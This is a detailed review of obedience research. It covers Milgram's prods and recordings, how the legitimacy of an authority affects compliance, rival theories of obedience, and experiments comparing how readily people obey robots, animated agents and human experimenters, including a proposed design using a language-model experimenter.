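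Götz and colleagues report that the appeal to the study's purpose persuaded only a few participants in either condition, whereas in the online study the appeal to the experiment worked best. These results don't necessarily conflict, because in Würzburg the appeal always came second, after one refusal, so it had the same disadvantage as Milgram's later prods. The stated purpose, finding out what destruction feels like, was also a weak reason to kill. A fair comparison would give some people the appeal as the first prompt when they hesitate, and would vary how worthwhile the purpose sounds.

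Compliance with the demand fell from 96% in the first experiment to 71% in the second, although the instructions for the beetles were the same. Götz and colleagues suggest that it fell because they had changed experimenters and stopped filming the sessions. If they are right about the experimenters, compliance depended a good deal on who spoke the lines, even when he kept to them closely.

### When Milgram's experimenter argued

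One session that Milgram excerpted in his book shows how far the experimenter could depart from his script. Gibson (2017), in *Developing psychology's archival sensibilities*, compared the excerpt with the tape. The participant, whom Milgram called Gretchen Brandt, was a 31-year-old medical technician who refused to go on after 210 volts. In Milgram's version, she and the experimenter take turns speaking in complete sentences, and his replies are fairly close to the script, but on the tape they interrupt each other and argue.

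The experimenter skips "Please continue" and opens by combining the second prod with his line about going on until the learner knows all the word pairs. He calls her "teacher", which Gibson takes as a reminder of the role she has accepted. When she says that the learner has a heart condition, he insists several times that the shocks are not dangerous. She then asks him to find out whether the learner wants to continue. None of the prods covers this request, so he has to make up an answer, and he says that he can't have any contact with the learner except through the microphone.

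Then he tells her that she has no other choice. She replies that they do have a choice, and he backs down, saying that if she won't continue they will have to stop the experiment. Gibson notes that the experimenter also tried backing down with other participants, and that it failed with them too.

Brandt's session slightly complicates the poor record of the fourth prod, because the experimenter gave the order and then admitted in the next sentence that it wasn't true. Researchers also can't easily calculate a success rate for each of Milgram's prods from the tapes, since the experimenter merged some and skipped others. Gibson's earlier paper, *Milgram's obedience experiments*, examines recordings from two of Milgram's conditions and finds that participants could draw the experimenter into negotiating over whether the session would continue.

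Matthew Hollander, who also studied the recordings, told PsyPost (2016) that many participants successfully resisted the experimenter, some by appealing to the golden rule and others by saying that the learner should decide. Brandt did both. She said that she wouldn't like it if it were happening to her, and offered to go ahead if the learner agreed.

Kaposi studied 140 sessions and found that the experimenter hardly ever tried to inspire or bully participants, and that participants quit as soon as they thought the experimenter was rude. Kaposi considers "Please continue" far from polite, because it brushed aside whatever the participant had just asked. That is his interpretation, and the tapes could equally show that people with mild doubts need only a mild push. Either way, participants were still responding to being told to go on, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists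 the experimenter's directiveness among eight factors that influenced obedience.

### Fixed lines or free conversation

In the Würzburg results, most people who complied did so before hearing any prod. This is one more reason to think that a virtual experimenter's inability to argue reduces compliance only a little. Designers should therefore take at least as much care over the opening instruction as over the prods.

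Software can also easily avoid the problem of the fixed sequence by choosing one of the four types of prod at random when a participant first hesitates. The researcher can then compare how many people continue after each type, when all of them have resisted exactly once. Writing several sentences of each type would help keep one odd phrase from deciding the result. A human experimenter could follow the same plan, but he would have to remember which line came next while a participant argued with him.

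The fourth prod is a poor choice for a machine because it persuades hardly anyone in person and misleads participants about their right to leave. Milgram's experimenter could at least take it back when Brandt challenged him, whereas a recording would leave the false claim uncorrected.

A fixed script would also contain no reply to Brandt's request that someone ask the learner, and it is hard to predict how she would have taken a recorded "Please continue". The same words may sound like a refusal to discuss the matter when a man in the room says them, but when they come from a machine, they may suggest that it hasn't understood her, and she might then decide that nobody is in charge.

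A large language model, a program that composes its own replies, could answer a participant's objections. It isn't known whether this would get more people to continue. The failed arguments on Milgram's tapes are a poor guide, because the experimenter had little to offer beyond his word that the shocks were safe. A model could adapt its reasons to each objection and would stay polite, which matters if rudeness makes people leave.

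Letting the model talk freely would bring back the confound in a worse form, because the most reluctant participants would hear the most arguments. If they then quit more often, arguing would seem to have backfired. To avoid this, researchers could randomly assign participants before the session to a model that may argue or one that must keep to fixed lines, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who never objected. An ethics committee would also want to know what the model might say, since it could generate an unapproved reassurance about the victim's health. It would be safer to have the model choose from replies the researchers have written in advance, though that brings back some of the limits of a fixed script.

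A model that argued well would also make obedience harder to identify. If it convinced Brandt that the shocks were harmless, she would give the next one because she had changed her mind, not because she treated the demand as binding. The break-off point would be the same in either case, so the researcher would have to ask participants, right after the model's reply, whether they still wanted to stop.

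## How much does the legitimacy of the instruction-giver matter, and why?

The same scripted line can come from a professor, another volunteer or a tape recorder. Milgram expected the speaker to matter, because he began from the observation that "the individual who is commanded by a legitimate authority ordinarily obeys". People can think an instruction-giver is legitimate, or entitled to give the instruction, for different reasons. Legitimacy of office depends on the speaker's position, such as being a scientist at Yale. Legitimacy of purpose depends on whether the aim seems worthwhile, and legitimacy of procedure depends on whether the session follows the rules of a proper experiment. Researchers can in principle vary each of these separately, for example by having a real professor run a pointless study, or run a worthwhile one carelessly.

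### Changing who gives the orders

When Milgram varied legitimacy, he mostly varied the office. He ran 23 versions of the experiment in 1961 and 1962, and his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, describes 18 of them. The counts below come from his handwritten data sheets, which Nick Haslam and colleagues consulted in the Yale archive for *Meta-Milgram*, their synthesis of the experiments. (Nick Haslam is not the Alexander Haslam who ran the online picture task.)

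| Who gives the orders, and where | Reached 450 volts | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| An experimenter in the room, at Yale | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | Nothing: this is the standard for comparison |
| The experimenter leaves, but participants can telephone him | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | Nobody watches the participant |
| The experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | Nobody watches the participant |
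| An ordinary man whom the experimenter has put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) | The experimenter is away |
| An ordinary man who only suggests shock levels | 4 of 20 (20%) | The experimenter is away and has left the level to the participant |
| Two experimenters who disagree | 4 of 20 (20%) | One of them says to stop, so stopping is also obedience |
| A second experimenter, while the first is the learner | 13 of 20 (65%) | The victim is a scientist |
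| An ordinary man, while the experimenter is the learner | 0 of 20 | The victim is a scientist, and no other scientist gives orders |
| An experimenter in a run-down office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | The learner mentions heart trouble; 26 of 40 (65%) continued in the matching Yale version |

Obedience fell by 40 percentage points when the experimenter left the room, even though he was the same scientist running the same study at the same university. Legitimacy evidently isn't enough without someone there to insist. People may find it embarrassing to refuse a man to his face, and an experimenter in the room can also notice hesitation and respond with a prod.

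The tape recorder in the third row was an early virtual experimenter. More people continued to the end with the recording than with only a telephone number, but with 40 people in each group, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. The people who heard the recording had also met the experimenter before he left, so any authority it had came partly from him.

In the version where a man only suggested shock levels, the experimenter had both left and withdrawn his demand, though textbooks often cite it as evidence that people don't obey an illegitimate authority. When the experimenter instead put another apparent volunteer in charge before leaving, obedience was 55%. Nick Haslam and colleagues count this man as an illegitimate authority too, and conclude that researchers may have overestimated the importance of legitimacy. That classification is debatable, because the experimenter's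 backing gave him some claim to authority, much as a deputy has. The two versions differ both in whether the experimenter backed the man and in whether anyone gave a real instruction, so we can't tell from them which affected obedience.

The versions with the experimenter in the learner's chair are better evidence that the legitimacy of the instruction-giver's office matters. Thirteen of 20 participants continued to 450 volts when a second experimenter gave the orders, but none did when the man who normally played the learner gave them. The victim was an experimenter both times, so his status can't explain the difference. Participants who refused the ordinary man may have been obeying the experimenter in the chair, who wanted to be let out, but that would also mean they gave more weight to the experimenter's office.

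When two experimenters disagreed, both still had the same official role, but participants got conflicting instructions, and anyone who wanted to quit had an order that supported him. The count of four comes from the second part of these sessions, because the first part ended at 150 volts.

Milgram's experiment in a Bridgeport office is usually cited to show that an institution's prestige matters, but it is weak evidence. Nineteen people there gave the maximum shock, compared with 26 in the matching version at Yale. But when Milgram repeated that Yale version with different men playing the experimenter and the learner, only 20 did, so changing the actors made nearly as much difference as leaving the university.

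### Pooling Milgram's versions

Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so comparisons between any two versions are unreliable. Nick Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 versions with 740 participants in total, 43.6% of whom reached 450 volts. They classified the versions by 14 properties and used logistic regression to estimate how each property changed the odds of reaching 450 volts, holding the others constant.

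Eight features of the experiment affected obedience. The instruction to increase the shocks had the clearest effect, with 49% of participants going to the end when it was given and 12% when it wasn't. The next clearest effect came from the example of fellow teachers who refused, which cut obedience to 10%. Obedience was also lower when the learner was closer, when he was a friend or relative, when the experimenter was away and when two experimenters disagreed. It was higher when someone else pressed the switch and, more surprisingly, when the authority was illegitimate.

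Nick Haslam and colleagues rank disagreement between experimenters last of the eight factors, but their ranking partly reflects sample size, and only 20 people faced that disagreement. By their model's estimates, it cut the odds of going to the end to about one-seventh, a larger effect than the experimenter's absence, which cut them to about one-third.

An illegitimate authority appears to raise the odds of obedience about fourfold, though the researchers admit that this estimate may be unreliable. The experimenter was away in both versions they counted as illegitimate, so the estimate depends on comparing these with versions in which he left and nobody replaced him. When he put another man in charge, 55% of participants went to the end, compared with 30% when nobody replaced him. The estimate therefore probably reflects the effect of having someone in the room to give orders.

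The model showed no reliable effect of moving to Bridgeport, but by a rough calculation from its margin of error, the move could have cut the odds of obedience by two-thirds or raised them by almost half.

The synthesis also omits some evidence on how the instruction-giver's official position affects obedience. It leaves out two versions in which continuing to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. In one, an ordinary man gave orders to shock the experimenter. In the other, the experimenter told participants to stop while the learner urged them to continue. Nobody reached 450 volts in either version. In the second, participants followed the experimenter even though the learner was willing to go on, but they may also have been glad of an excuse to stop.

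In Milgram's experiments, the experimenter's characteristics and the teacher's relationship with the learner explained similar amounts of the variation in obedience, so the authority alone doesn't account for much of that variation. But these relative contributions depend on what Milgram chose to vary and how strongly, so they may not hold outside his laboratory.

### An instrument or a follower?

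Milgram's explanation was the agentic state, in which people act as the authority's instruments. If he was right, legitimacy of office should matter most, because the authority's status puts people in this state. Obedient people should also feel less responsible than those who refuse, and take little notice of the victim's suffering.

Lawfare's review *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* identifies two weaknesses in Milgram's theory. Milgram had no independent evidence that participants felt responsibility shift to the experimenter, and he couldn't explain why some people in the same situation refused.

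According to the rival explanation, engaged followership, people continue because they identify with the authority's purpose and think it worthwhile. In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) extend this even to tyranny, arguing that people may identify with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous. If this explanation is right, legitimacy of purpose should matter most. People who identify more with the experimenter would go further and still feel responsible, because they have made his goal their own, while people who identify more with the learner would refuse.

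Milgram's versions of the experiment don't separate the two theories well. An ordinary man has no scientific position or obvious connection with science, so both theories predict that people will obey him less. Only 3 of 20 participants went to the end when the learner was a friend or relative. This fits engaged followership, since they presumably identified with the learner, but affection would also explain it.

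Neither theory easily explains the distress of participants in Milgram's laboratory. Uzelac and Yang note that participants were far from emotionally detached, although people in an agentic state should be. Committed followers should not have been so distressed either, unless they also identified with the learner.

*Shock Treatment*, by Alexander Haslam and colleagues, also discusses Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to extermination camps. The philosopher Hannah Arendt portrayed him as an ordinary bureaucrat who concentrated on train timetables and didn't think about the passengers. More recent historical work describes Nazi functionaries as people who knew what they were doing, believed in it and found creative ways to do it. Eichmann's zeal fits engaged followership much better than the agentic state. But he had served his cause for years, while Milgram's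 participants had been in the laboratory for less than an hour, so they may have obeyed for different reasons than he did.

On the other side, Lawfare's reviewer describes a book in which the psychologist Emilie Caspar revives Milgram's theory. She interviewed people who took part in the mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda, and many said they were just following orders. That may be true, but anyone who took part in a massacre has a strong reason to say it.

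### Does identification predict obedience?

In 2012, Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Smith asked social psychologists and students to estimate how much participants in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would have identified with the experimenter and the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters estimated more identification with the experimenter. But Le and Caspar (2026), in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, object that the raters had been told to treat identification with the experimenter as high, at 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* adds that the expert raters expected more identification with the learner than with the experimenter in one of Milgram's best-known versions, which had one of the highest rates of obedience.

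Alexander Haslam and colleagues brought this research closer to what participants felt by restaging Milgram's procedure with 14 actors in character. They ran the standard version and four variants, and the actors' shock levels differed between variants much as participants' had in Milgram's laboratory. Actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks.

This weakly supports engaged followership. Only fourteen people took part, and an actor may have based both the character's loyalties and the character's willingness to give shocks on the same idea of who the character was. The researchers measured identification but didn't manipulate it, so they can't tell whether it made people continue. The theory says people follow the purpose of the research, but the variants changed the circumstances of the session instead.

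Le and Caspar tested the link with real shocks. They used the method that Caspar (2021) introduced in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, in which two volunteers take turns giving and receiving shocks. They recruited 70 people in Ghent, Belgium, in pairs of strangers. Beforehand, the researchers worked with each person to set a shock strength that was mildly painful but that the person agreed to bear up to 96 times.

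The participant giving the shocks sat in a different room from the victim and watched the victim's hand twitch on live video. Through headphones, the experimenter told the participant to give a shock in 64 of 96 rounds and not to in the other 32. Participants thought she was speaking from another room, but the orders were recordings with added background noise. She was effectively a virtual experimenter for this part of the session, though everyone had met her.

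Participants refused to give a shock in 22.4% of all rounds on average, or about a third of the rounds in which the experimenter ordered one, though some never refused. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter" from 1 to 7, and the researchers split them at the median into high- and low-identification groups. The two groups refused about equally often. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times more likely if identification with the experimenter made no difference than if it did.

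The result counts against a strong link between identification and obedience, but the groups were not very far apart. The low group averaged 4.46, above the middle of the scale, so few participants can have felt very distant from the experimenter. The researchers also chose a sample size meant to detect a very large difference, so they could have missed a modest one. Giving the questionnaire late is unlikely to have hidden a link. People who had just defied the experimenter would probably report weaker ties with her, which should make identification and obedience look more closely linked.

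A supporter of engaged followership could reply that the statements measured attachment to the experimenter, whereas the theory concerns commitment to a cause. A participant can like an experimenter without caring about her research. Le and Caspar described the task only as social decision-making and didn't emphasise its value to science, so they gave participants little sense of a cause to identify with. The study therefore tests attachment to the person in charge much better than it tests legitimacy of purpose.

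Another of their results supports the idea that people obey because of the instruction-giver's position. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about respect for authority refused less often, with a correlation of −0.41. A scale of right-wing authoritarianism gave almost the same figure, −0.42. A general belief in obeying people in charge may matter more than feeling close to the particular person giving the instructions. The researchers found these correlations in an exploratory analysis of many measures, so another study would need to confirm them.

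Participants who felt more responsible also refused somewhat more often, as Milgram's theory predicts. But they rated their responsibility only once, at the end, when those who had given many shocks had an obvious reason to play it down.

### Changing the purpose

Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues tested engaged followership more directly in 2025 by changing only the study's stated purpose. They told some participants that the memory study was a commercial marketing test and others that it served science. Both groups obeyed equally often, which is hard to explain if people continue because they value science. Both *Becoming a teacher* and Le and Caspar describe this study.

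Le and Caspar accept that people might identify with whatever project they are told about. This would preserve the theory but make it very difficult to test, since almost any purpose would count as a cause they could identify with. A useful comparison would include a purpose that participants find plainly worthless or objectionable.

Some evidence points the other way. Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience findings*, reports a series of studies in which the perceived status of a scientific discipline affected people's willingness to follow instructions. Varying status may not isolate the effect of legitimacy, though, because a more prestigious discipline may make the research seem more valuable as well as making the researcher seem more entitled to give orders.

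In a replication that varied the instruction-giver's gender but kept the professional role the same, participants obeyed women as often as men. Petrova reports a suggestion that professional rank can override stereotypes about who should lead. This fits the agentic state theory slightly better than engaged followership, although participants may have identified equally with the men and the women.

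*Becoming a teacher* describes a change to the participant's role instead. According to its title, people who really teach the learner can be less obedient than people who only test him. Having their own job to do for the learner may make it harder for them to see themselves as mere instruments of the authority. But teaching also creates a bond with the learner, so engaged followership can explain the result just as well.

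Neither theory fits all these studies well. The office theory has better support, mainly from the versions with a scientist in the learner's chair and from the correlation with respect for authority. But this doesn't establish that people stop feeling responsible, the distinctive part of Milgram's theory. People can defer to someone because he is a scientist and they assume he knows what is safe, and still feel responsible for the shocks.

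### When the procedure breaks down

Hardly anyone has deliberately varied the legitimacy of the procedure. One of Milgram's versions came close. The learner agreed to take part only if he could leave whenever he wanted, so the experimenter overrode the learner's terms by insisting on continuing. Sixteen of 40 participants went to the end, compared with 25 in the standard version. The effect was no longer statistically reliable in Nick Haslam's synthesis, which took the other properties into account.

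The tapes that Kaposi and Sumeghy studied are more informative because the breakdowns in procedure were unplanned. Petrova reports that obedient participants broke the five-step procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for disobedient participants before they quit.

Milgram's participants could hardly have misunderstood what to do. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins writes that they practised the full cycle seven times. The experimenter told them to follow the procedure exactly and left printed instructions on the desk. Even so, many later skipped steps such as announcing the voltage.

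According to Robbins, obedient participants talked over the learner in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, compared with 9.4% for disobedient participants. If the learner couldn't hear a question, he would fail it and get another shock. The experimenter sat nearby but rarely corrected anyone. He had scripted lines for participants who stopped giving shocks, but not for those who ruined the memory test.

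The overall rates of rule-breaking could exaggerate the difference between the groups, because both groups broke more rules as the protests grew and only the obedient group stayed for the last shocks. The figures for talking over the learner are better evidence of a difference, because the obedient group did this more at every point where he protested. Seven of the disobedient participants made no mistakes before they refused.

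Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the experiment lost its legitimacy once participants were no longer running a memory test. Nothing then justified the shocks, and the laboratory became a place of unauthorised violence. They think the experimenter helped to cause this by staying silent. The stated rules no longer applied, but participants still knew that he expected shocks. Kaposi and Sumeghy compare this to coercive control, in which one person traps another without open threats. Kaposi had earlier argued that participants were vulnerable to the violence hidden in the experimenter's smallest utterances.

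Stress may instead have caused the errors. A shaking, sweating man may well forget to announce the voltage, and may read the next question quickly because he can't bear to listen to the screams. Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that the tapes don't show why people broke the rules, and that anxiety, forgetfulness or a deliberate way of coping could all be involved.

The timing of the errors doesn't show whether stress or a collapse of the rules caused them. Errors increased with the learner's protests, as they would under stress, but stayed frequent after he fell silent and his screams could no longer distract anyone. This fits a collapse of the rules, although participants who feared that the learner was unconscious or dead may have been more stressed than before. The difference between the groups also fits either explanation. Those who talked over the learner may have continued because they heard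 less of his suffering, or they may have been trying to get through a session they had already decided to finish.

Stress seems the simpler explanation for why the errors began, since it needs no assumption about what participants thought of the experiment. The experimenter's silence may explain why the errors continued, because a single reminder could have stopped at least some of the skipping.

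Whatever their cause, the errors are a problem for engaged followership. If people continued for the sake of science, they should have taken more care over the test than people who were about to quit, but they took less. They may still have wanted to help science without noticing that they were spoiling the data. The errors also count against the simple view that obedient participants were instruments of the experimenter, since they disobeyed many of their instructions. However, they kept doing the one thing the experimenter insisted on, which is consistent with a narrower version of Milgram's theory, in which people follow the demands that the authority enforces.

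A virtual experimenter could test these readings, because a program can correct every lapse for half the participants and none for the rest. If the errors come from stress that is unrelated to the experimenter's silence, corrections should reduce them without changing how far people go. If silence helps to trap people, those who are corrected should find it easier to quit. Engaged followership instead predicts that they will continue for longer, because the session still looks like proper science. The program would have to stop participants in both groups from talking over the learner, since otherwise those who are corrected would also hear more of his protests and might quit for that reason alone.

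## Do people obey a virtual agent or a robot as they obey a human experimenter?

Since 2013, several teams have compared a machine with a human instruction-giver on the same task. In some experiments people obeyed the machine as readily as the person, and in others they stopped obeying it much sooner.

### Embarrassing tasks on a video call

In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) told 60 women, 54 of them psychology students, that they would be trying out a new creativity test. Each participant sat alone and took instructions over what seemed to be a video call from a woman named Gloria Smith. Gloria was an animated character for half of them and an amateur actress for the other half. The researchers ordered 18 tasks roughly from least to most uncomfortable, based on other people's ratings. The early tasks were harmless, such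 as finding rhymes for "tree". Later, Gloria told participants to dance the chicken dance, gallop across the room like a horse and throw a coffee cup on the floor.

If a participant refused, Gloria asked whether they wanted to do the task after all. If they still refused, she reworded the task in case they had misunderstood it. If they refused again, she said goodbye.

Participants completed an average of 14.3 of the 18 tasks with the character and 14.4 with the actress, and 45% of all participants completed all 18. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times more likely if the type of instructor made no difference than if it did. Participants found the actress more likeable, but rated the two instructors about equal in authority and reported similar stress and shame with either.

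By a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, the true difference could still be two or three tasks in either direction. Some refusals may have had little to do with who was asking. Nine women stopped at only the sixth task, when Gloria asked for their favourite joke. The raters had found this task less uncomfortable than dancing, and some of the women probably stopped because they couldn't think of a joke.

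A bigger limitation is that participants saw the human instructor only in recordings. The actress imitated the character's scripted behaviour, and a hidden operator played the clips one after another. Few participants suspected that the call wasn't live. The actress was therefore almost as much a virtual experimenter as the animated Gloria. The study is good evidence that an animated face works about as well as a real one on a screen, but it can't show what a person in the room would add.

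Schneeberger and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Menne in which a person or a small humanoid robot called Nao gave participants eight tasks of the same kind. The share of participants who did all eight was 77% with the person and 76% with the robot.

### Ten shocks on a robot's orders

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure. A professor ordered 20 participants, and a humanoid robot ordered another 20, to shock someone in the next room, who was really an actor. The shock generator had ten buttons, and the session went no higher than 150 volts. The team screened out people who might know Milgram's experiment.

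According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 people instructed by a professor pressed all ten buttons, as did 18 of the 20 instructed by a robot. The two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8. Maj said that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had previously shown that people will hurt another person because a robot tells them to.

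The groups were small, so two identical results of 90% are not strong evidence that the robot had as much authority as the professor. A 95% confidence interval, a range that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated studies, shows how large a difference the study could have missed.

For 18 people out of 20, a standard formula for small groups (Wilson's) gives an interval of about 70% to 97%. The robot's true rate could therefore be about 20.1 percentage points below the 90% that the researchers observed, and the professor's could be about 7.2 points above it. It is unlikely that chance pushed both results that far in opposite directions, so the usual method (Newcombe's) doesn't simply add the two distances. It squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

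√(20.1² + 7.2²) ≈ 21.4

The two groups had the same result, and the interval for the difference runs from 21 points less obedience to the robot to 21 points more.

If 90% of people would obey the professor and 70% would obey the robot, an experiment with 20 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. With 18 people obeying the professor, the difference would have been significant only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. The study was more likely to detect a very large difference. If only half of people would obey the robot, it would have found a significant difference about three times in four.

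### Renaming files for 80 minutes

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, did find a very large difference, using a boring but harmless task. Two of the researchers describe the study in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants at the University of Manitoba changed the endings of computer files from .jpg to .png by hand, supposedly to produce examples for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they felt they had provided enough data.

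Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the rest had a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. If a participant tried to quit, the experimenter used up to four prods. The experimenter first asked the participant to continue because the team needed more data, then reminded them that the team still didn't have enough, then said it was essential to go on, and finally said that the experiment required it. These prods are milder than Milgram's, and none includes the false claim that the participant has no choice.

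With the actor, 86% of participants continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot. Participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and many then went back to renaming files, although the researchers had expected people to more or less ignore it. Some said afterwards that they had continued even though they thought the robot might be broken.

IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss* quotes the paper's statement that the 46% continued even after indicating they wanted to quit. This meets the definition of a binding demand, so it is clearer evidence than the shock study's button counts.

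The comparison between the robot and the actor is harder to interpret, because they also differed in how they replied. A hidden operator controlled the Nao, using both prepared and improvised replies. The researchers made these replies less varied than the actor's because they thought people would expect this of a robot. They also told participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which it signalled with a blinking light on its chest. A slow and repetitive human experimenter might have lost some authority too. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), a technical report on the experiment, limits its conclusion to "our particular robot".

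The groups may also have been very small, since the two percentages match 12 people out of 14 and 6 out of 13. If those were the actual counts, the method used above for the shock study gives a range of 4 to 65 points for the true difference.

### Coaches for civilians and cadets

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) matched the person and the robots more closely in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*. Their participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles and practised until they felt ready for a test. An experimenter introduced a coach called Alex and left the room. After each image, Alex announced how many vehicles the participant had correctly identified. After every 25 images, the computer displayed an invented score just above the pass mark to make participants think they were ready.

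When a participant pressed the button to move on to the test, Alex urged more practice. The first prompt was "Please continue with practice." By the fourth, Alex said that the participant's performance was sufficient but that continuing was "absolutely essential." The practice ended at the fifth attempt to move on, and there was no test. The researchers measured the time between the first and fifth attempts.

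The first study tested 60 civilians, who continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach, 9.6 with a Nao robot and 9.8 with a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner that the team had fitted with a plastic shell and a camera. The second study tested 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who continued for 27.6 minutes with a human coach and between 7.8 and 11.4 with three different robots. The team had already published some of the cadet data in 2019, so the earlier paper doesn't count as separate evidence.

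The robots ran on a program with no hidden operator. Every coach, human or robot, kept to the prepared lines and ignored any question the script didn't cover, so the human coaches had no advantage in conversation. Yet people continued for more than twice as long with a human coach as with a robot. Participants identified the vehicles about equally accurately with every coach, so those with a robot were still making an effort.

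The results for the cadets are harder to interpret because their human coach was a fourth-year cadet and most of the participants were in their first year. They may have practiced for so long with her partly because she was senior to them. Cadets complied with robots about as much as civilians did, which suggests that training in following orders doesn't carry over to orders from a machine.

The researchers also excluded seven civilians who didn't finish within the hour, and who may have been among the most compliant in the study. If most of them had the human coach, the real gap is larger than the published one.

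Some of this compliance was a response to advice rather than obedience to a demand. In the second prompt, the coach told participants that their performance could be improved. Someone who believed this would practise more because she no longer thought she was ready. So the gap may exist partly because people trust a human's judgement of their performance more than a robot's. Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them much.

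### Does it matter what the machine looks like?

The Manitoba researchers then varied the robot's body. On the file-renaming task, 38% of participants obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed a computer server fitted with lights and sound, compared with 46% for the Nao. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues found no effect of the robot's body on obedience (*Please Continue, We Need More Data*, 2016). They report the same figures for the human and the Nao as the 2013 study, so the two studies probably share those participants.

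Their shorter paper, *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, also compares a robot that participants thought was acting by itself with one they thought a person was controlling remotely, and again finds no effect on obedience. This is surprising if a robot gets its authority from the people behind it, because a robot that someone is visibly operating should then be harder to refuse. But only 32 people took part, divided between several conditions. One person changing his mind could account for the gap between 38% and 50%, and the study could easily have missed a real effect of autonomy or appearance.

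Haring's data are stronger on appearance. On a 0-to-100 scale of human-likeness, the Roomba scored about 0.4, the Nao scored 46, and Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall, scored 27. The team added Baxter for the cadets because they suspected the first two robots were too small and cute to have much authority. But Baxter had the shortest compliance time of the three, although the differences between the robots could be due to chance.

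Whether the coach is in the room seems to matter a little more. The half of the civilians who had their coach beside them continued for 15.6 minutes, and the half who saw the coach by live video continued for 11.7. This difference just missed statistical significance and reached it only after the researchers adjusted for how long people had practised before the first prompt. Haring and colleagues cite earlier work in which people complied more with a robot's odd requests when it was in the room than when it was on a screen.

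People also obey human experimenters more when the experimenter is physically present. Milgram's participants obeyed less when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, and Dolinski, who tested 40 people in each of four conditions, found more obedience when the experimenter was in the room. A machine's physical presence may therefore increase obedience even if its appearance has very little effect. However, no robot in these studies could pass for a person, so people might respond differently to a much more lifelike one.

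### Why the results disagree

In the most recent of these comparisons, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues also gave people repetitive work (*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, 2025). They found 75% obedience to a human supervisor and 63% to a humanoid robot. They call the robot's rate "notably lower" in the paper, while Maj called it "slightly lower" in an announcement by SWPS University. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require about 230 people in each group.

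| Study | Task | With a human | With a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneeberger and colleagues | Up to 18 embarrassing tasks | 14.4 tasks on average | 14.3 (animated character) |
| Menne | Eight embarrassing tasks | 77% did all | 76% (Nao) |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Ten shocks | 90% gave all | 90% (humanoid robot) |
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files for 80 minutes | 86% finished | 46% (Nao) |
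| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Extra practice with radar images | 21.5 minutes on average | 9.6 (Nao), 9.8 (Roomba) |
| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Extra practice with radar images | 27.6 minutes on average | 8.8 (Nao), 11.4 (Roomba), 7.8 (Baxter) |
| Maj and colleagues | Repetitive work | 75% obeyed | 63% (humanoid robot) |

Chance could explain some of the disagreement. A true gap of 12 points, the size found in Maj's study, is within the shock study's interval (21 points either way). It is also within the file-renaming study's interval, if that study's groups were as small as they seem. The three results could therefore reflect the same moderate gap, which one team missed and another overestimated.

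Chance can't explain the difference between Schneeberger's results and Haring's, so something about the experiments themselves must differ. We can compare the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual participants differ from one another. In Schneeberger's study the observed gap was close to zero, and the true gap is unlikely to be much more than half a standard deviation. In Haring's studies the gap was about 1.4 standard deviations among civilians and larger among cadets.

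Obedience in the shock study was also so high with both experimenters that there was little room for a difference to appear (a ceiling effect). If the Polish learner first asked to be released at 150 volts, as in Milgram's later versions, the session ended just as the experimenter's authority began to matter. But a ceiling effect doesn't explain the results of the embarrassing tasks, where more than half of Schneeberger's participants and about a quarter of Menne's stopped before the end.

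The length of the task could explain more. Suppose a constant share of the remaining participants quits in every ten minutes of file renaming. That share would be about 2% with the human experimenter, which leaves 86% after 80 minutes, and about 9% with the robot, which leaves 46%. After the first ten minutes, 98% would still be working for the human and 91% for the robot. An experiment with 20 people in each group would almost certainly miss that gap, but it would grow to 40 points by the end of the session. Giving ten shocks takes much less than 80 minutes, so participants in the Polish study may have had too little time to quit on the robot.

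This calculation assumes that people quit at a steady rate, which may be wrong. But Haring and colleagues mention that Cormier's participants protested earlier and more often to the robot than to the human, which is consistent with people quitting faster under the robot from the start.

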